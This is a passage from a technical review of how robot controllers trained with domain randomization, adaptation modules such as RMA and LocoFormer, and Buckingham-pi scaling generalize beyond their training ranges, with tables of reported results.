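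The controller's design also mattered. This one chose foot positions. Controllers trained with the full randomization to choose joint angles instead succeeded in 0 to 90% of runs, depending on the stiffness and damping of the joints. There were no hardware tests.

### Two visual changes at once

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent set of paired tests, on robot arms that work from camera images. It tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The tests changed the camera position, lighting, background, image noise, object layout and the arm's starting pose, first one at a time and then in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. The model had not trained on these changes, and without them it succeeded in about 97% of trials.

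If two changes caused failures independently, the success rate with both would be roughly the product of the success rates with each change alone. The measured rate was 2 to 11 percentage points lower than that for every pair, and the interaction was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs. The table shows four of them.

| Changes | Success with each alone | Product | Success with both |
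|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 57.3%, 85.8% | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| Background and noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 61.3% | 51.1% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| Layout and lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 58.9% | 57.2% |

The true interactions are probably stronger than these gaps suggest, because some tasks are harder than others under almost any change, and that alone would raise the joint rate above the product.

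The result also depends on using a product as the baseline. Moving the camera lowered the model's success rate by about 40 points and changing the starting pose lowered it by about 58, so adding the two losses gives a predicted success rate of about zero. The measured 19% is lower than the prediction from multiplying the rates and much higher than the prediction from adding the losses. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to state which baseline they used.

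Fei and colleagues then trained a version of the model on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, noise, instructions and added objects. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting pose, which the new data didn't include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. They did not repeat the paired tests, so their results don't show whether training on separate changes also closes the gap for combinations.

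Progress since then has been just as uneven. The model in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), trained only on the standard tasks, scored 88.4% with a moved camera, up from an earlier model's 80.2%. With a changed starting pose, it scored 36.6%, up from 36.3%. Most of these changes affect what the robot sees rather than how it moves, so they show that interactions can be common but not how strongly factors such as payload and friction interact.

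### Sampling that follows the shape of the problem

Independent ranges can't exclude an impossible corner of the training box without also discarding workable combinations. In the mass-and-strength example, an engineer would have to raise the minimum strength to 0.83 to exclude the failing corner, which discards a sixth of the box to remove a 48th of it. A distribution that links the two factors could remove just that triangular corner.

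GoFlow, the method in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, learns such a distribution. It uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution and can calculate the probability density of each draw. The method adjusts the controller and the distribution p to maximize

average return + α · entropy of p − β · change in p since the last round

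so the distribution moves towards settings where the controller scores well, while the entropy term pushes it to spread out and the last term slows it down. Each round trains the controller on draws from the flow, tests it on uniform draws from the whole box and then updates the flow. In a two-factor demonstration where the solvable settings formed a ring or a line of separate patches, the flow reproduced their shape. Methods that give each factor its own independent distribution could not.

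The main comparison deliberately used oversized ranges. Coverage is the share of the whole box where the controller's return passes a chosen threshold. The last two columns give the average of the worst tenth of returns.

| Task | Factors | Coverage, uniform | Coverage, GoFlow | Worst tenth, uniform | Worst tenth, GoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 6.0% | 13.8% | −920 | −821 |
| Ant | 1 | 1.4% | 5.6% | 362 | 198 |
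| Quadcopter | 1 | 0% | 1.0% | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Quadruped | 5 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 0.1 | −2.8 |
| Humanoid | 4 | 19.5% | 27.4% | 657 | 377 |
| Gear insertion | 3 | 0% | 3.5% | 8.6 | 14.2 |

GoFlow had the highest coverage on every task, but this is weak evidence that linking factors caused the gain. The ant and the quadcopter each had only one factor, so there was nothing to link. The quadruped's body mass ranged up to 200 kg, and concentrating on lighter bodies could explain much of its improvement. On the ant, quadruped and humanoid, GoFlow also did worse than uniform sampling in the worst tenth of cases. Its training had moved away from settings where the controller did poorly, which is sensible if those settings are impossible to handle but harmful if the real robot matches one of them.

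A real arm inserted a gear in nine of ten trials with a controller trained using GoFlow, in six with uniform sampling and in three without randomization. The difference between nine and six could easily be due to chance. No task had more than five factors, so it is unclear how well a flow would learn a 20-factor problem, where the impossible combinations are much harder to find.

### Is every new combination an extrapolation?

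A well-known argument in machine learning implies that a controller trained over many factors almost always extrapolates. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as testing on a point inside the convex hull of the training samples, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. They claim that this almost never happens in more than 100 dimensions. Since image classifiers work well anyway, they conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of performance.

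They support the claim with a threshold for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier ones if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

and almost surely outside it if N is smaller. For d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion samples. For 20 factors it is only 51 and for 30 factors 1,092, so by this formula even a very short training run would make every later draw an interpolation.

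Their own measurements don't fit those numbers. With 50,000 training images reduced to 20 dimensions by a random projection, only 12% of test images from one dataset and 41% from another fell inside the hull. With 30 dimensions, the shares were about 0% and 15%. Images aren't uniform draws from a ball, but the larger problem is that the formula comes from a theorem about how many points one can draw before any of them lies inside the hull of the others. It takes far more points before a typical new point falls inside the hull.

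Random draws from a d-dimensional box must number about 2.14ᵈ before their convex hull fills most of the box. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid worked out this threshold in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) give the figure in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, along with a threshold of about d^(d/2) draws for a ball.

| Factors | Formula in Balestriero and colleagues | Threshold for a box | Threshold for a ball |
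|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 4 million | 10 trillion |
| 30 | 1,092 | 8 billion | 10²² |

These limits hold for large d, so they are only a rough guide at 20 or 30. They suggest that after ten million episodes, a new draw from a 20-factor box would usually lie inside the hull, while one from a 30-factor box would usually lie outside it. Balestriero and colleagues' argument therefore applies to a realistic training run with 30 factors, even though their formula implies that it does not.

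But whether a draw lies inside the hull is a poor predictor of whether the controller will cope. If the factors don't interact, a controller can handle a combination outside the hull as long as it has learned each factor's effect. The history controller in the Gran Turismo test took in 50 observations and actions at a time, well over 100 numbers. By the convex-hull definition it was almost certainly extrapolating constantly, yet it finished every lap run with settings inside the training box.

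Points inside the hull can also be far from anything in training. If a controller trained only at the corners of a box, the hull would cover the whole box, even though the controller had never trained on a robot near the middle of it. In Benad's motor-reversal tasks, the hull of the switch's two values, 1 and −1, includes 0, where the motors do nothing.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, challenged the claim on different grounds. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, activity varied along only a few dimensions, and along fewer in better models. Most test samples there fell inside the hull of the training samples, but closeness to the training data correlated better with accuracy than being inside the hull did.

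Distance to the nearest training draw is a useful measure for domain randomization too, if it counts only the factors that affect the robot. After ten million uniform draws of 20 factors, the nearest draw to a new combination typically differs from it by about 14% of the range in each factor. A thousand times as many draws would reduce that only to about 9%. If just three of the factors affect the robot, the nearest of the original ten million draws is less than 0.3% of a range away, measured in those three factors.

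## Can adaptation or physical scaling carry a controller beyond its ranges?

Some methods change how the controller responds to an unfamiliar robot instead of changing the training ranges. An adaptive controller uses its recent motion to estimate what has changed, then adjusts. Physical scaling converts an unfamiliar robot's measurements into those of a familiar one. Both have worked well outside the raw training ranges, though often because the new case was more similar to the training cases than it appeared.

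### An estimate from half a second of motion

When a robot carries a heavy load, its knee lags further behind a command to straighten. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this lag to build Rapid Motor Adaptation for the Unitree A1, a quadruped that weighs about 12 kg. The method later served as a baseline in the racing and TRON 1 experiments.

In the first of two training phases, the simulator supplies 17 numbers describing the current conditions: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses them into a code of eight numbers. The controller receives this code, the robot's state and the previous action, and outputs 12 target joint angles. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the controller choose actions.

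Those 17 numbers aren't available on a real robot, so the second phase trains the adapter network to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. On the robot, the controller runs 100 times a second and the adapter 10 times.

The adapter must be trained on bad walking as well as good. If the correct code drove the robot while the examples were collected, they would contain only smooth walking, and the adapter's first mistake on a real robot would produce motion unlike anything in its training. Kumar and colleagues let the untrained adapter's own estimates drive the simulated robot, labeled the resulting motion with the correct codes and repeated the process as the adapter improved. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in an earlier adaptive controller. The first version did much worse than a controller given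 the true factors, but three to five rounds of retraining on its own mistakes nearly closed the gap.

A code is also easier to estimate than the factors themselves. Extra weight and weak motors can both make the legs lag, and half a second of motion may not show which is responsible. The adapter needs to tell them apart only if they require different actions.

### How far RMA went past its ranges

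Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in simulation on ranges slightly wider than those in training.

| Factor | Training range | Test range | Farthest distance past the edge (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05–4.5 | 0.04–6.0 | 0.34 |
| Joint stiffness setting | 50–60 | 45–65 | 0.5 |
| Joint damping setting | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.25 |
| Payload | 0–6 kg | 0–7 kg | 0.17 |
| Shift in center of mass | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.1 |
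| Motor strength | 0.90–1.10 | 0.88–1.22 | 0.6 |

The factors also changed more often during the tests, about ten times per full 1,000-step episode instead of four. The next table gives averages over three training runs, with 1,000 episodes each.

| Controller | Success | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates the 17 factors directly | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
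| RMA with the adapter turned off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| True-factor controller | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA's success rate was within three percentage points of that of the controller that received the correct code. Estimating the factors directly gave a lower success rate than plain randomization, which supports using a compressed code.

These scores combine tests inside the training box with tests outside it. If the simulator drew one value uniformly for each row of the first table, about one set of values in ten fell entirely inside the box. The rest had at least one factor outside, usually only slightly. The more frequent changes also made the test harder, so we can't attribute all the failures to extrapolation.

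In hardware tests, the A1 carried up to 12 kg, which is both its own weight and twice the heaviest training load (δ = 1), with a high success rate over five trials per load. With the adapter turned off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward above 8 kg. With the adapter on, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs with plastic over its feet. Training had included friction as low as 0.05, so the sheet's friction was probably inside the training range.

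A supplement to *RMA* extends the simulated tests to payloads of 15 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.0125. In these tests, RMA did better than the other methods that had no access to the true factors. The coefficient is below the training range by only 0.8% of the range's width, but it is a quarter of the lowest value used in training. At that friction, a foot would slide on any slope steeper than about 0.7 degrees, so some of the tests on uneven ground may have been impossible for any controller.

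### Inputs that training never produced

The true-factor controller remained the best in all of these simulations. In the racing tests at Grand Valley, by contrast, it completed the track with fewer of the unusual cars than any other controller. Yu and colleagues were also surprised to find that their controller did better outside the training range with estimated factors than with the true ones. A network may respond badly to a correct value that it never received in training.

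The leaning robot shows how a controller can succeed or fail beyond its training range. Each step multiplies the robot's lean by 1.2 − b·k, so the ideal gain k for a push of strength b is 1.2/b. Suppose a network receives b and has learned the ideal gain for every value from 0.5 to 1.5. Many networks are made of units whose output is a straight line with one bend, so the network's output is a straight line beyond the last bend. Training hardly constrains the slope of that line beyond b = 1.5.

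| Gain above b = 1.5 | Robot stays up until b reaches |
|---|---|
| Continues at the ideal gain's slope at the edge | 2.87 |
| Continues twice as steeply | 2.16 |
| Stays at its value for b = 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Follows the formula 1.2/b | no limit |

The first two rows describe controllers that receive the true b. Their training scores are identical, but their tolerance limits lie 1.37 and 0.66 range widths past the edge. The third row describes a controller whose estimate of b never rises above 1.5, perhaps because its training targets never did. That estimate is wrong for every larger b, yet this controller's tolerance limit lies farther past the edge than that of the second. An inaccurate input that resembles those seen in training can therefore be safer than an accurate one that does not. However, an adapter's output is not guaranteed to stay within the region seen in training, because unfamiliar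 motion can also produce an unfamiliar code.

The formula in the last row works for every b because it contains the physics. An engineer who knew the equation could calculate b from one step of motion. A network trained on examples learns to match the formula's values over the training range, but it may not learn the formula itself.

In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) suggest another reason why an inferred code might do better than the true value. If the reward trains the encoder and the controller together, the code can keep only what matters for that controller's behavior. On a simulated four-legged robot with varying torso mass, their method's total score over training was 62,282, compared with 57,552 for a controller with no information about the mass and −20,673 for one that received the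 true mass. On MountainCar, though, the true value gave about twice the score of the inferred code. These scores come from the training settings, so they show that true values can disrupt learning but not how the controllers perform outside the training range.

An estimate can also follow changes during an episode, which Biedenkapp counts as an advantage of learning from a history of observations. But the robot has to stay upright long enough for the adapter to detect the change. When a push acts in reverse, the leaning robot passes 45 degrees within a tenth of a second, and RMA would have updated its code about once by then.

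### Training data for robots that nobody simulated

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, start from a single training setting and use derivatives to estimate what would have happened at nearby ones. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a function Q(s, a, ξ), the return to expect after taking action a in state s when the factors have the values ξ. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

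Q(s, a, ξ) = R + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′, ξ) ]

where R is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Both R and s′ depend on ξ. Suppose the simulator has run only at ξ₀, and write f for the function that gives the next state. The context-enhanced Bellman equation has the same form but replaces both quantities with straight-line approximations:

s′ ≈ f + ∂f/∂ξ · (ξ − ξ₀)

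R ≈ R₀ + (∂R/∂ξ + ∂R/∂s′ · ∂f/∂ξ) · (ξ − ξ₀)

Here R₀ is the reward at ξ₀, and f and all the derivatives are also evaluated at ξ₀. The reward has two correction terms because a factor can change the reward both directly and through the state the robot reaches. The algorithm takes a recorded step, picks a nearby ξ at random, corrects the next state and the reward, and trains on the result as if it had come from a simulator set to ξ. The controller receives ξ as an input.

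This works for the leaning robot because its next lean, 1.2x minus b times the push, is linear in b, so a step recorded at b = 1 gives the exact outcome at b = 2. It is less convenient for a pendulum's mass m, because the acceleration from a given torque is proportional to 1/m, which is not linear in m.

| Mass, relative to training | True effect of a torque | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|
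| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

In the approximation, the motor has no effect at twice the mass and pushes backwards beyond that. A controller trained on such data would learn to push in the wrong direction. Describing the robot by 1/m instead of m makes the approximation of the torque's effect exact.

Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in Q grows at most with the square of the distance from ξ₀, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. The proof requires smooth physics and a low discount factor, γ. If one step can enlarge a difference between two states by 20%, as with the leaning robot, and the controller's push changes as much as the lean does, γ must be below 0.42. A reward four steps ahead would then count for about 3% of its value. Robot training typically uses a γ near 0.99, so the guarantee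 doesn't apply there, although the method may still work.

In experiments, it often did about as well as real domain randomization around the training setting. On a pendulum that had to hold a chosen angle, both methods consistently beat ordinary training at a single setting when gravity or the target angle changed. On HalfCheetah, where the target speed varied instead of the robot's physics, both kept nearly their full performance for targets between 0 and 2, while the performance of ordinary training began to decline. For targets above 2.6, ordinary training did best.

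The method needs the simulator's derivatives with respect to each factor, and the true factors as inputs during use. Its assumption of smoothness fails when a foot suddenly slips or leaves the ground. Within those limits, it produces approximate training data for unsimulated settings with little computation. This extends the training range slightly but doesn't prepare the controller for settings beyond the new edge.

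### Eighteen seconds of memory and 100,000 robots

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, used a much more resource-intensive method. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, proportions, masses and motor settings. They trained one controller to move all of them without giving it a description of any robot.

Half a second of motion is too short to identify a robot this unfamiliar. LocoFormer uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and can draw on up to 896 past time steps, or about 18 seconds. It also retains this memory after a fall. During training, the robot could fall and restart several times in a practice period before a final attempt. The reward covered the whole sequence, so the controller could earn more reward by using early failures to improve later attempts.

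Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, with 1,000 environments for each. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance to its goal.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 s of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Receives the robot's geometry, 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
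| Older type of memory network (GRU) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A correct description of the geometry of TRON 1, the point-footed robot from Dai's experiments, did little to help the controller with the shorter memory. However, it is impossible to say which of the two differences from LocoFormer mattered more.

Most of the ten robots probably resembled some of the 100,000 generated ones, so much of this test may be interpolation between body designs. A few features were new, however. The Berkeley Humanoid has two sets of angled hip joints, where the generated two-legged robots had at most one, and the Unitree G1 has joint axes offset in a way that the generator couldn't produce. LocoFormer scored 0.98 and 0.96 on these two robots at the first attempt.

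A second test doubled the randomization ranges. Robots stayed up longer with more practice time, and they kept improving over several seconds. If each range doubled symmetrically, the farthest values lay half the original range's width beyond its edge. With ten factors, only about one draw in 1,000 would have fallen within all the original ranges. Liu and colleagues don't give the ranges, so their result can't be converted into kilograms or friction coefficients.

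The tests on real robots included changes that no generated robot had. With one knee locked, a Go2 tipped forward, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked after two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, a robot stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely and moving forward. A two-legged configuration with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. These demonstrations have no success rates, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens. By comparison, Bai's Go2 baseline couldn't stay balanced with locked front knees.

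Training this broadly seems to teach the controller to find out how a body responds, and that skill may carry over to new bodies better than a particular gait does. This training took about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for one robot. The robot must also be able to fall a few times safely, so learning on the third attempt is acceptable for a small quadruped on a mat but not for a humanoid on a staircase.

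### When a heavier pendulum is the same pendulum

Physical scaling depends on a theorem that Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. An equation relating n physical quantities that involve d independent units, such as kilograms, meters and seconds, can be rewritten as a relation between n − d numbers without units. Two systems with the same values of these numbers behave identically, apart from scale. Engineers rely on this when they test a small model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel.

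Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applies the theorem to controllers. His main example is a frictionless pendulum of mass m and length l that a motor must swing upright. With θ as the angle from upright and τ as the motor's torque,

m·l²·θ″ = m·g·l·sin θ + τ

Dividing by m·g·l gives

(l/g)·θ″ = sin θ + τ/(m·g·l)

The mass now appears only in the last term. If the mass and the torque both double, the equation doesn't change, so the pendulum moves exactly as before. A controller that outputs torque in newton-meters therefore needs its output doubled, but one that outputs a fraction of the motor's maximum torque needs no correction if the new motor is twice as strong.

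Length also changes the timing. A pendulum twice as long takes about 1.41 times as long to make the same movement, so its speeds are lower by that factor. To reuse a controller π from pendulum 1 on pendulum 2 under the same gravity, an engineer scales both its input and its output:

τ₂ = (m₂·l₂ / m₁·l₁) · π( θ, θ′ · √(l₂/l₁) )

The torque limit divided by m·g·l must match between pendulums. Girard also matches the weight that the cost function gives to errors relative to effort. Without that match, the scaled controller still swings the pendulum up in the same way, but it may not be optimal for the new cost. For each of three versions of the task, he computed optimal controllers for a regular pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy. Within each version, both numbers matched across the pendulums, and the rescaled controllers were identical except for small errors from the grid he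 used.

A raw value outside the training range can therefore give a scaled value that training covered, and a raw value inside the range can give one that training did not cover. Suppose training covers masses from 0.5 to 1.5 kg on a 1-meter pendulum with a torque limit of 5 newton-meters. If g is 10 m/s², the scaled torque limit runs from 0.33 to 1.

| Test pendulum | Mass | Scaled torque limit |
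|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, limit of 10 N·m | outside the range | 0.5, inside |
| 2 kg, limit of 5 N·m | outside the range | 0.25, outside |
| 1 kg, limit of 2 N·m | inside the range | 0.2, outside |

The numbers don't always have to match exactly. Girard found that when the torque limit is at least ten times the error weight, the controller almost never reaches the limit, so changing the limit within this range has little effect. He calls such a range a regime.

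Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, tested the method on controllers trained in ordinary units, as existing controllers might be. They trained a controller for a real pendulum in simulation, with a mass of 1.07 kg, a length of 0.37 m and a torque limit of 1.6 newton-meters, then tested it with other masses, lengths and torque limits. Two of the test settings, at 0.74 kg and 1.73 kg, had almost the same scaled torque limit as the original, about 0.41. The scaled controller worked over a wider set of conditions than the unscaled one, both on this pendulum and in simulations with masses and lengths from a tenth to ten times the original.

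They also scaled a HalfCheetah controller to robots with between half and twice the original mass and leg length. The controller lost no performance when all the proportions matched. When they changed the body's length separately, scaling no longer guaranteed success, but the scaled controller usually did better than the unscaled one. A longer body made the robot less likely to flip over, and extra torque did not harm the pendulum. Scaling carried these existing tolerances over to robots of other sizes but did not add new ones.

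Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, instead train the controller on scaled quantities from the start. After training in one setting, their controllers stabilized a pendulum and a cart-pole over a larger range of masses and lengths than controllers trained in ordinary units. They counted a run as successful if the system had stopped moving at the end of the episode, so a pendulum at rest away from its target could count. Their written formula for the pendulum also divides torque by m·g instead of m·g·l, so the result has units of length when it should have none. If the experiments used this formula, the results for length may not show what correct scaling can do.

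### What scaling can't absorb

A resized HalfCheetah stays dynamically equivalent to the original only if its joint stiffness scales with m·g·l, its damping with m·√(g·l³) and its motor inertia with m·l². Pascoa and colleagues could set these values in a simulator, but the motors, gears and materials that a manufacturer chooses for a larger robot rarely follow all of these rules.

Friction in a pendulum's bearing adds another dimensionless number, the damping divided by m·√(g·l³). Doubling the mass with the same bearing halves this number, so the heavier pendulum swings more freely than the scaling predicts. Charvet and colleagues left friction out of their scaling because it had little effect on their cart and pole, but it may have a larger effect on a geared robot leg.

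The effect of a given delay is proportional to √(g/l). A delay of 20 milliseconds on a pendulum a quarter as long has the same effect as 40 milliseconds on the original, because the shorter pendulum swings in half the time. Sensors cause similar problems. Rescaling a speed reading also rescales its noise, and a gyroscope that can't measure above a certain rate has the same maximum on a small, fast robot as on a large, slow one.

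The friction coefficient between foot and floor has no units, so rescaling mass, length or time cannot make an oily floor equivalent to a dry one. Soft ground adds another unitless number, the ground's stiffness relative to the robot's weight and size.

A payload usually breaks the match as well, because it makes the robot heavier without making its motors stronger. The 2 kg pendulum whose torque limit stayed at 5 newton-meters had the same mismatch.

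Scaling also requires someone to measure the mass and length, which Charvet and colleagues consider their method's main weakness. An adapter could estimate both values from motion, but its estimates would have to be accurate beyond its own training range.

### Which cases are really new?

RMA's 12 kg load was twice the training maximum, but the demand on the motors is closer to the robot's total weight divided by motor strength. The heaviest robot in training weighed 18 kg and its motors could be 10% weaker than normal, which is equivalent to a 20 kg robot with normal motors. The test robot weighed 24 kg. The test was therefore a full range width past the edge in payload, but only 0.2 widths past it in the scaled measure, motor strength per kilogram. Dai's narrow-range controller trained with up to 22 kg in total and failed at 34 kg, which is 1.6 widths past the edge by the same scaled measure,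 ignoring any variation in motor strength.

This explains at most part of why one robot walked and the other fell. The A1 has four legs instead of two, and without its adapter it stopped moving with loads above 8 kg. A load also changes the robot's balance and inertia, which have their own scaled numbers.

With exact physical scaling, the controller receives the same inputs as in training, so the test is interpolation in the rescaled coordinates. The context-enhanced Bellman equation enlarges the training region by adding approximate data. RMA's test with a 12 kg load and LocoFormer's with a locked knee are better evidence of extrapolation, because the conditions were still new in some respects and the controllers' network weights stayed fixed. Even so, the controllers probably succeeded partly because these conditions resembled something in training, as when a heavy robot moves like one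 with weak motors.

Adaptation of this kind can't handle a change that calls for a response the controller never learned. If none of the codes that the controller can use fits the robot's motion, a more accurate estimate won't help. New data from the robot can still help, as when Dai and colleagues retrained a controller on about 30 minutes of motion for each condition. But the robot must first move well enough, or fall safely enough, to collect those data.
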